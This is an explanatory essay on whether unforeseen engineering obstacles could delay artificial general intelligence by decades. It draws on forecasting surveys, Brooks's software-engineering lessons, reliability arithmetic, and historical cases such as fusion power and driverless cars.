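# Could engineering obstacles delay artificial general intelligence by decades?

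## What is being claimed when someone says engineering obstacles could delay AGI by decades?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do practically every cognitive task a person can. The term was adopted by a small group of researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines in the 1990s, when talking about it could make a scientist look like a crank (Musser, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, 2026). AGI is now the declared goal of some very rich companies, and forecasts of its arrival have moved from the middle of the century toward the near term. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues found that shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power in their review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

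Some forecasters think that people who expect AGI soon are leaving something out. Building AGI is an engineering project, and engineering projects run into trouble that nobody planned for. As premises, the argument goes like this:

1. AGI needs capabilities that no existing system has.
2. Complex projects meet problems that their planners did not list.
3. Some of those problems take decades to solve.
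4. So a forecaster should leave real probability for AGI arriving decades from now.

The essayist Brian Tomasik made an early version of this claim in his 2014 essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. He estimated about a 75% chance of human-level AI within roughly 300 years, barring major disasters, which leaves about a 25% chance that it comes later or never.

Because the conclusion is only about probability, nobody has to prove that a decades-long obstacle exists, only that one is likely enough to matter. To use invented numbers, if there is a 60% chance of a serious problem that nobody has listed, and a 20% chance that such a problem would delay researchers by more than twenty years, the chance of a long delay from this cause alone is 12%.

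The argument depends mostly on the claim that some engineering problems take decades to solve. Unforeseen bugs often delay software projects by months, but that alone is no reason to expect AGI in 2060. The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that researchers won't find a way around the problem. An unexpected shortcut could also make AGI arrive sooner.

### Impossible, probably decades, or possibly decades

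An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, best given as a probability distribution over years. The median is the date with half the probability on each side, and the tail is the probability assigned to much later dates.

For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading figure among people who expect AGI soon, puts more than a tenth of the probability after 2050. His most likely single year is 2028, and his median is 2030. The forecast, which the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter standard than the definition above.

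So someone famous for short timelines agrees that AGI *might* take decades, though he does not think it *probably* will. People often confuse these two claims with each other and with a third, that AGI is impossible.

Someone who says AGI will probably take decades puts their median arrival date decades away. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is close to this view, with a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Sarma and colleagues describe a more sceptical camp that expects current methods to hit fundamental limits and puts AGI in the 2050s or later. The claim that AGI *might* take decades is much weaker, and almost anyone with a spread-out forecast accepts it. They disagree about how likely a long delay is, since "might" can mean a 5% chance or a 40% chance.

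If AGI is impossible, there is no delay to estimate. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible. They reason that computers run algorithms, and that algorithms implement mathematical models. In their view, human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living body in a changing natural and social world, and mathematics can only partly model such systems.

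They argue that machine learning does not avoid the problem, because a trained system performs reliably on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as its training data, and the distribution of real-life situations changes. They call such processes "non-ergodic", meaning that the average over time along one path differs from the average across all possible paths. For example, suppose each round of a gamble multiplies your money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round.

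This shows that good results on past data don't guarantee good results in the future, but it doesn't show that AGI is impossible. People are generally intelligent even though they also learn from a past that differs from the future. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the models' high test scores are due in large part to contamination, where test questions and answers leak into the training data. They point to an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from a popular coding test, which found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of those flaws made the test reject correct solutions, though, which lowers scores. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Leaked answers can't explain that, because nobody had solved those problems before.

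In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues tried to prove mathematically that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows too large to be practical. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) showed that the proof fails because it covers learning from arbitrary data, whereas human behaviour is highly structured. The same reasoning would imply that computers cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, which they have been doing since 2012. Guerzhoy adds that nobody has proved AGI inevitable either.

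The argument from engineering obstacles assumes that AGI is possible and is about how long building it might take, so it doesn't depend on any of this.

### Obstacles with names and obstacles without

Some obstacles are already known. AI companies may run short of chips, electricity, or text to train on. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that language models will have used up the high-quality public text written by people sometime between 2026 and 2032. Another obstacle is achieving continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends, as a new employee learns on the job. Forecasters can at least start to quantify problems like these. For text, they can estimate how much exists, how fast companies are using it, and what might replace it.

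An unforeseen obstacle is a technical problem that no current forecast includes and that researchers must solve, or work around, before AGI. Forecasters have no quantities from which to calculate the delay, so they must rely on indirect evidence, such as how often similar projects met nasty surprises and how long those lasted. In *Artificial general intelligence as a continuation of existing software and societal trends*, Tomasik takes steady progress as the default but still thinks several unforeseeable shocks are likely along the way.

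The line between the two kinds of obstacle moves as people learn more. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which could solve extremely hard problems but had great trouble working out what its user wanted. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz remarks that people had thought models were past this kind of trouble. The problem came as a surprise, but it has now been identified, and OpenAI says it will work on it for its next releases. It is also a small problem, and an obstacle that delayed AGI by decades would have to be far larger.

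Many people name a specific obstacle but also allow for others. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the neural-network method behind today's AI), thinks language models lack an internal model of the world and the capacity to plan. He has also said that the time to human-level AI "has a long tail", which allows for other obstacles.

### Effective compute, time horizon and takeoff

Three more terms come up constantly in this debate.

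Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. If a company doubles its computation and also finds a method that needs only a third as much to get the same result, effective compute rises sixfold. Researchers track it because progress comes from both sources. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, not counting gains from better algorithms.

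An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, defined the measure and keeps a running record in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert programmer five hours, its 50% time horizon is five hours, even if the model finishes in ten minutes. METR calculates time horizons from over a hundred software tasks, so they are a poor guide to other work, such as nursing or negotiation.

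Takeoff is the transition from AI that does a modest share of cognitive work to AI that does all of it or far surpasses people. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), asks whether human-level AI will arrive suddenly or many years after systems that are nearly as capable. Takeoff is slow if AI takes twenty years to go from doing a fifth of all office work to doing all of it, and fast if it takes eight months. Takeoff speed is separate from the timeline, since AGI could arrive in 2060 and still arrive suddenly.

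### How the definition changes the question

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. For the "full automation of labor", which sounds like nearly the same target, the date was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute this 69-year gap partly to how the questions were worded, so neither date can be trusted much to within a decade. Even so, a claim that AGI is decades away is hard to assess without knowing what the speaker means by AGI.

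The claim also depends on whether the speaker means the technology or its effects. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it changes the economy. After American factories began adopting electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. AI's economic effects could be similarly slow to appear after AGI exists, but that would not be a delay to AGI itself.

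By late 2026 some people thought AGI had already arrived. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to judge whether Astra met the definition, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Others did not, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Astra had done very well on the ARC Prize Foundation's reasoning test, but the foundation said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh expected Astra to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting it was "sort of" here.

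The most careful case for saying yes came earlier in the year in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* article by four academics (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They measure AI against an individual person. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they argue that it is unfair to require a machine to know everything or do every cognitive task, because no person can. They rank the evidence in tiers, from adequate conversation, through expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads, to revolutionary scientific discoveries. They conclude that leading models had already passed the first two tiers, and that general intelligence does not require the last.

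That is a reasonable way to use the word "general", but people who warn of decades usually mean something broader. Erdil's forecast concerns all remote work, and the survey asked about every task. Both compare AI with the whole workforce, and a system can match one well-educated person across many subjects while falling well short of that. Brockman and the forecasters of long delay could therefore both be right.

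The opposite trick is to raise the bar each time a model clears it, which would keep AGI decades away forever. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see clearly that they will walk into it, but once inside they argue about when the mist began. Ord thinks it had already begun by 2026, but would set the bar for AGI a bit higher than the academics in *Nature* do. Measured against a fixed bar of practically every cognitive task a person can do, AGI had not arrived by December 2026.

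### What AI could and could not do in December 2026

AI had come close to AGI in some areas. An Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself and other helpers around the clock for eight days, and the result boots on a laptop, with its own windows, login screen and installer, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026). Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tests new models, asked the same model to turn a tiny keyboard into a games console. There were no public instructions, so it read the code of the keyboard's apps and wrote six working games at the first attempt. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, using a definition limited to intellectual work at a computer.

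AI was further from mastering ordinary office work. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Hindustan Times reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the leading score in November, at 53.9%. Robotics was improving quickly from a low base. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for its immediate predecessor.

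Reliability lagged behind peak ability. In one test, a model answers analysts' questions about real spreadsheets and reports, with five separate attempts at each question. IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts, so it got more than a third of them wrong at least once. Mollick found that the remaining gaps were no longer simple errors or invented facts, which made them harder to describe.

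## Why might AGI need thousands of separate solutions and not a few insights?

How long AGI takes to build depends partly on whether general intelligence comes from one powerful method or from thousands of parts. Somebody could find a single method next year, and the rest might follow quickly. Thousands of parts would each bring their own engineering problems, so building AGI would be more like building an operating system, where no single discovery makes the remaining work easy.

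Tomasik leans toward the view that AGI would need thousands of separate solutions. He treats AGI as a huge software project and reasons from how software projects usually go. He guesses that thousands of people work on Microsoft Office, which is far simpler than a mammal's brain.

His estimate of about 75% within 300 years is dated, since he last revised the essay in January 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT. It was higher than he would have given as a student, when he thought AI programs were "just a bunch of hacks". Then he studied cognitive science and decided that the brain is also a collection of fairly dumb algorithms, joined together very well. That made AGI look more achievable to him, although he thought joining the algorithms together would take a great deal of work.

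### Details, essence and bottlenecks

The economist Robin Hanson worked as an AI researcher for nine years, until about 1994. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Hanson recalls that he never saw a choice of architecture, or overall system design, make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. Getting many details right mattered much more. Hanson thinks of the brain as a large stock of well-honed modules, and of "intelligence" as a name for being good at many mental tasks. A machine that did well across a wide range of tasks would probably need thousands of good modules, so improving one thing would not make it much smarter.

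Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, had a more general reason to expect slow work. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986) he divided the difficulties of software into accidental and essential ones. The accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as slow machines and awkward programming languages. The essential difficulty is working out the interlocking concepts that make up the program itself. When engineers make a program bigger, they add different parts rather than more copies of the same one, and the parts interact, so complexity grows faster than size.

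Brooks thought that most of the big gains up to 1986 had come from removing accidental difficulties, and that such gains couldn't continue. If a share *f* of the work disappears completely, the whole job goes at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, so a tenfold speedup requires removing at least nine-tenths of the work. Brooks doubted that accidental difficulties still made up that much of it, so he predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

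François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, wrote in 2017 that when one part of a system improves, "other parts of the system will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks". He was arguing against the idea of runaway self-improving AI, and he repeated the point in an interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*. But it applies to any system with uneven abilities. For example, a machine that reasons brilliantly but misreads one invoice in ten would be a poor accountant.

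Tomasik expected the worst bottleneck to be joining the parts. AI already had modules for recognising images and playing games, but he thought it lacked a way to combine them into an agent that could work out which ability to use, and when, in pursuit of a larger goal. He didn't think researchers could solve this by scaling up existing methods.

### Why many parts make a schedule long

In his 1975 book, *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks described how big projects go wrong when planners assume that each task will take as long as it ought to. That may well be true of one task, but a large project has many, some of which can't start until others finish, and the chance that they all go well is tiny.

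Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI needs 100 parts, and each has an independent 1% chance of having a problem that takes a decade to solve. The chance of at least one such problem is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 parts, it is practically certain. No single part looks worrying, and nobody can tell beforehand which one will cause a delay.

Even when two components work perfectly on their own, they can fail when an engineer connects them, because each makes a slightly different assumption about the other. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and 1,000 parts form 499,500. Testers can't find these faults until the parts are built and connected, so the faults appear late in a project. Brooks recommended spending a third of a schedule on planning, a sixth on writing code and half on testing. Few of the projects he examined had planned for that much testing, but most ended up doing it, and many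 were on schedule until they tested the whole system.

Fixing a defect can also introduce another, and Brooks put the chance of this at 20% to 50%. Since the new defects also need fixing, a program with 1,000 defects needs 1,250 to 2,000 repairs. Brooks also cites Lehman and Belady's study of successive releases of a large operating system. The number of modules grew steadily, but the number disturbed by each release grew exponentially. Eventually programmers spend all their effort repairing damage from earlier fixes and have to start again with a new design.

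Brooks is best known for arguing that hiring more people makes a late software project later. The people who are already behind have to train the newcomers, who then have to coordinate with everyone else. Some of the work also has to happen in a fixed order, however many people are available.

All this is good evidence that large projects run late, but weaker evidence that AGI would be delayed by decades. Brooks's figures are rules of thumb from the mainframe era, and thousands of problems take a very long time only if they must be solved in sequence. Suppose there are 2,000 problems and each takes a team one year. If they are independent, 200 teams can solve them all in ten years, but if each depends on the one before, the work will take 2,000 years.

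The hard parts may also be a small minority. According to software engineer Steve McConnell's article *Software Quality at Top Speed*, IBM found that 57% of the errors in its IMS project were in 7% of the modules. Error-prone modules cost about four times as much to develop as normal ones. Such a project has thousands of parts but perhaps only dozens of serious problems, and engineers who find the bad modules early can redesign them.

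Tomasik's experience with estimates has a similar limit. He writes that he often misjudges how long a coding task will take by a factor of two, and sometimes by four or even ten. A forecaster whose median is 100 years away should therefore take seriously anything from 25 to 400 years. But for someone who expects AGI in four years, a fourfold underestimate means it takes sixteen years, and only a tenfold one means forty. Estimates can also be too long, so the same experience is a reason to allow for AGI arriving earlier than expected.

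### The price of another nine

Many parts also make a finished system unreliable, because a long task gives it many chances to fail. If a single mistake ruins a 100-step task, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time.

| Success rate per step | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|
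| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it can complete about 690 steps with the same odds. In general, the number of steps is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. This is one way to think about METR's time horizons. If the steps take a person about equally long, halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

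Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it requires eliminating nine out of every ten remaining failures, and those are the hardest to find. At a 1% failure rate, engineers see about ten failures in 1,000 trials, while at 0.1% they need about 10,000 trials to see ten. Brooks noticed the same thing with ordinary bugs. The last difficult ones take longer to find than the first, though programmers expect the end of testing to go quickly. Each extra nine of reliability can therefore take as much work as the one before, or more, which could plausibly make a project look nearly finished for years.

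The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system never notices them. People make mistakes constantly and still finish long jobs because they check their work. If an AI gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its effective success rate is 99.9% per step, and its chance of finishing the 100-step task rises from 37% to 90% without any improvement in the underlying skill. Claude Fable 5.2 and its helpers must have done something like this when they worked for eight days on an operating system. A job of that size surely has many thousands of steps, and without repairs even a very low error rate would have made it fail.

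Programming suits this approach unusually well because it's obvious when a program doesn't run, whereas a legal memo with a subtle mistake looks just like a good one.

GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions on the spreadsheet test right on all five attempts. It's also unclear from this result whether the model is unreliable or lacks some ability, and those problems call for different engineering. If it were equally likely to slip on any question, its accuracy would be about 91% per attempt, and the problem would be reliability. If it always failed the same questions and always passed the rest, its accuracy would be 62.5%, and it would be missing some ability.

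### One method, many skills

The opposing view is that intelligence has a simple core, and that a machine that learns well enough will pick up the details by itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has defended this view for years. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews his debate with Hanson, which began in 2008, about whether one AI could get far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks. They disagreed partly about whether a big insight can replace a lot of detailed work.

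The best example in Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) is the game of Go. Human players built up their knowledge over a long history, and nobody could become a master by starting from nothing. DeepMind's AlphaGo began with a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used a simpler design and learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Within three days it was far better than any person.

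He also thinks bottlenecks are overrated, because people work around them. The world economy didn't stop growing in 1200 when some input ran short. He points out that showing *some* extra time or experience is necessary doesn't show that a lot of it is. This is a serious problem for anyone who argues that AGI is decades away because it has many parts. The 63% in the example above depends on every part being necessary, with no way around it.

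Tomasik replied that Go is too easy an environment, with a board that fits on a grid and a short list of legal moves. DeepMind's earlier system had learned dozens of Atari video games with one program, but it scored 0% on *Montezuma's Revenge* until researchers added a form of curiosity that made it explore. Real life is much messier. Tomasik said that even a machine that could only print strings of fewer than 50 letters would have more options than there are atoms in the observable universe.

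That example has not held up well. Language models produce strings of letters, and they handle the enormous number of possible strings by generating one short piece of text at a time. Engineers used to build separate systems to translate, summarise, answer questions and write code. A model that has learned to predict text can do all of these with some further training. Brooks remarked in 1986 that speech recognition and image recognition seemed to have little in common. Researchers have since used the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, for both.

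Learning also avoids much of what Brooks considered the essential difficulty of software, which is specifying, designing and testing a set of interlocking concepts. Developers choose an architecture, data and a training goal, and the network forms its own internal structure without anyone specifying the concepts inside it. Brooks partly anticipated this when he advised programmers to "grow" software a little at a time. His model was the brain, which is too intricate for anyone to have designed in advance. But developers still have to test a system that was grown, and testing is harder without a specification to test against.

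The brain offers evidence on both sides. As Tomasik notes, blind people can use their visual cortex to process sound, which suggests that the brain uses one general learning procedure for many tasks. But it also has specialised structures for reward and fear, and linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition think that humans inherit much of the machinery for language. Even if children need that machinery, language models can learn grammar from enough text, so the linguists' view is now weaker evidence that AI needs a separate solution for language.

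### Did architecture matter after all?

Hanson's claim about architecture can be tested, at least for one kind of progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much computation the transformer and the LSTM, the older design it replaced in language modelling, needed to predict text equally well. They also removed smaller improvements from a modern transformer and measured how this changed the computation it needed.

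Most of the small improvements reduced the computation by less than a factor of 1.5, but the advantage of the change in architecture grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, the researchers credit the new architecture with a 352-fold saving, out of a total of 3,360-fold from all the advances they could account for since 2012. Because these gains multiply, the architecture's share of the total is the ratio of the logarithms, log 352 / log 3,360, or 72%.

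An earlier estimate of the transformer's contribution was much lower. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed 230 past models and estimated that the transformer's advantage was about sevenfold, or 20% of the total gain. They said this might be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more computation effectively, which is roughly what Gundlach and colleagues later found. But the later result depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in those experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), thousands of times fewer than a leading model.

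If the extrapolation is even roughly right, Hanson's rule fails for the most important architecture change of the past decade. He may still have reported his own experience accurately. The transformer's advantage is modest in small experiments, and computers in the 1980s and early 1990s were so limited that a researcher could have tried out designs for nine years without seeing a dramatic difference. Tomasik's similar claim, that no single advance in AI brings an improvement of many orders of magnitude, also looks too strong now.

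The experiments give the other side some support. The researchers multiplied together the separate gains from all the changes they tested and predicted a 21.7-fold saving in small models, but the actual saving from combining the changes was 7.9-fold. The improvements interfered with each other, much as Brooks would have expected.

Getting good results from the new architecture also took a lot of careful work. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published rules for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more text. The rules were wrong, partly because the researchers had tested only small models and had left some parameters out of the count. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected them in 2022. The mistake hardly mattered in small experiments, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 budgets it would have multiplied the cost of reaching a given performance by 3.7. It was a typical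 integration fault, in that it showed up only when somebody assembled the full-sized system, and researchers found it in about two years.

### What has held up since 2014

Tomasik's list of missing modules has held up worse than the rest of his argument. He thought that the AI of his day largely lacked general common sense and the ability to plan in complicated settings, and that scaling wouldn't supply them. Models now have a good deal of both. They have also begun to address the problem of joining modules together. When Fable 5.2 split up the work on its operating system among its copies and helpers, it was deciding which abilities to use and when, which Tomasik had called the hard part.

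His worry about reliability has held up much better. In late 2026, scores on tests of office work were still far below the near-perfect reliability that long unsupervised jobs require. Models also get worse in some ways as they improve in others. GPT-6.2 Astra had trouble working out what its users wanted, which at least resembles Brooks's two steps forward and one step back.

Brooks's idea of conformity also still applies. He wrote that much of the complexity in software is arbitrary, because a program has to fit human institutions and other people's systems, which differ only because different people designed them. Office procedures differ in the same arbitrary way. One firm approves expenses over £500 by email and another uses a form, and a newcomer can't deduce which, however intelligent they are. People learn such details on the job. An AI that could do the same would not need a separate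 solution for each firm, so one missing ability may be enough to handle thousands of workplace details. If researchers can't find a general way to provide that ability, engineers will have to deal with the details one by one, and Hanson's picture will be accurate for a large part of the economy.

Even if AGI needs only a few more insights, it could take a long time. Tomasik cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in 2017 expected AGI to need at least half a dozen major breakthroughs. Researchers published the LSTM in 1997 and the transformer in 2017, so the change from one to the other, which Gundlach and colleagues found so valuable, took twenty years. They add that a method of this kind can look unimpressive in small experiments, or even do worse than existing methods, and show its advantage only when somebody funds a large experiment. The next such method may already be in a paper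 that nobody has tried at scale.

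## How well have past forecasts of hard technologies allowed for obstacles?

Brooks wrote about software projects that ran months or years late. Predicting a delay of decades is a much bigger claim, so it helps to know how often other technologies have been delayed that long. The usual example is fusion power.

### Fusion power

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. He predicted that within two decades someone would learn to control fusion, the reaction that powers the Sun and the hydrogen bomb. TIME's *The Atomic Future* reported that he expected useful electricity from it by 1975. Bhabha insisted he was being conservative, though some scientists thought the forecast highly optimistic.

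A fusion reactor has to heat a plasma (a gas so hot that electrons break free of their atoms) to about 150 million degrees and stop the heat escaping. Physicists knew this would be hard. In 1959 the IAEA, the United Nations' atomic agency, listed the remaining steps as taming the plasma, getting more energy out than went in, and then generating power in the conventional way. But physicists badly underestimated how hard the plasma would be to tame.

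*50 Years of Controlled Nuclear Fusion in the European Union* (Vandenplas and Wolf, 2008) describes how heat loss kept recurring as a problem in fusion research. Most early machines lost heat far too quickly. In 1968 a Soviet team announced that its tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber, held heat 50 times longer than the usual rule predicted, and laboratories around the world switched to tokamaks. Then in 1980 researchers found that the more they heated the plasma, the worse it held its heat, so a working reactor would have to be very large. Turbulence seems to be the main cause. In 2008 physicists still couldn't predict from theory how well a new machine would perform.

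Fusion research progressed rapidly throughout this period. The standard measure of progress is the plasma's density times its temperature times how long it holds its heat. This rose about 25,000-fold between 1968 and 1991, doubling roughly every 19 months. In 2008 it was one-sixth of what a reactor needs. At the earlier pace, closing the gap would have taken about four years, but it required a much bigger machine. Several governments began designing one, ITER, in 1988, agreed on a final design in 2001, and started preparing the site in France in 2006. In 2024 ITER's managers postponed full operation with reactor fuel until 2039.

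Money was also a problem for fusion. In 1976 American planners compared several budgets and warned that the smallest might never lead to a power plant. Actual spending later fell below that level.

Only one machine has got more energy out of fusion than it put into the fuel, Shankland (2026) acknowledges in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, written for CFS, a company that hopes to build the second. The National Ignition Facility in California first did so in 2022, but running its lasers took about a hundred times as much energy as the fusion released. No experiment has produced more electricity than it used, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*, a Romanian summary of a *Financial Times* article from September 2026. The summary also reports that ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, says no fusion plant will be connected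 to the grid in the next five to ten years.

Some companies disagree. Helion has promised to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Shankland's company, expects to switch on its test machine in 2027 and connect a power plant to the grid in the early 2030s, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026). Even if that goes to plan, fusion electricity will arrive more than 55 years later than Bhabha forecast.

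### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have also run late, though by much less. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave desert, and the best one covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile course. The next year five vehicles finished a similar race. That progress made the promises that followed sound reasonable. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people could use driverless cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel by 2021. Elon Musk said in 2015 that Tesla was about two years from complete autonomy, and he was still making similar promises a decade later.

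The obstacle for self-driving cars was the enormous number of rare situations on ordinary roads. A car can handle almost every situation and still be too dangerous to drive unsupervised. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but kept reclassifying her, and that its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

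Showing that a driverless car is safe also takes a very long time. Americans have about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a driverless car had the same death rate, *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% at *n* = 3/*r*, or about 275 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Simulations and data on minor crashes can shorten the process, but a simulation contains only the situations that somebody thought of or recorded.

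Ford gave up on its driverless-car venture in 2022. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, and by 2026 it was carrying paying passengers in several American cities. Brin's forecast was therefore about three years too early for the first passengers, and much further off for everyone else. Waymo still chooses which areas its cars serve, whereas a person who learns to drive in one town can drive in another.

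### Technologies that came early

Other technologies have arrived sooner than experts expected. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction in uranium at about 10%. Less than four years later, he ran the first one in Chicago. The Soviet Union connected a nuclear power station to the grid in 1954. Vandenplas and Wolf write that engineers achieved the main aims of fission technology "astoundingly quickly". This success, they write, encouraged the early optimism about fusion, so a recent and closely related example misled the physicists of 1955.

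Wilbur Wright later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903.

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the human genome in fifteen years, and it announced completion in April 2003, about two years early. Sequencing machines had improved quickly, and a private company, Celera, had started a competing effort. But the announced sequence left out about 8% of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches that the methods of the day couldn't piece together. Researchers finished those only in 2022. Whether the project was early or 17 years late therefore depends on whether the goal was a useful genome or a complete one. AGI could easily follow the same pattern, with useful systems arriving before any that meet the definition, which covers practically every cognitive task.

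### Why the late ones come to mind

People remember fusion because it is late. When a technology arrives on time, people get used to it and forget the forecast. The forecasts people remember are therefore a biased sample. As an invented example, suppose that out of 100 technologies, 30 come early, 40 come on time and 30 come late. If people remember 20 of the late ones, 3 of the early ones and no others, they will think that 87% of technologies come late.

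The forecasts that people remember are also unusual, so it's a bit unfair to say that "the experts" promised fusion by 1975. Bhabha's prediction became famous because it was bold and came from the president of the conference. A year later, the American physicist Richard Post wrote that some physicists would call fusion impossible when they heard about the technical problems. At the next Geneva conference, in 1958, Bhabha kept to his date, but nearly all the scientists there thought practical fusion was many years off, according to TIME's *Monster Conference*.

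A handful of famous cases, including fusion, show that hard technologies can run decades late, but we can't tell from them how often this happens. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of a long delay needs a reason to think AI is different from fusion, and someone who gives it a 60% chance needs evidence beyond fusion.

A fairer test would collect many forecasts before checking how they turned out. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, thought the most thorough study of this kind was Carie Mullins's from 2012. It suggested that extrapolating measured trends usually gives better forecasts than asking experts. Forecasters still have to choose the right trend, however. Fisher and Severini (2025) recall in *Making AI Inevitable* that the historian Henry Adams turned the doubling rate of coal output into a general law of progress and concluded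 in 1909 that progress would become practically infinite by 2025.

### What AI researchers used to expect

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, famously and wrongly predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. But when Donald Michie surveyed British and American computer scientists in 1973, almost all of them thought human-level computing was at least 20 years away, with answers roughly split between 20 years, 50 years and longer. Those who said 50 years were predicting 2023, which looks fairly good today.

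Muehlhauser found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect afterwards, partly because they had learned from earlier failures. The 1980s boom was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. So the popular story that AI researchers have been promising human-level machines in twenty years ever since the 1950s is mostly wrong.

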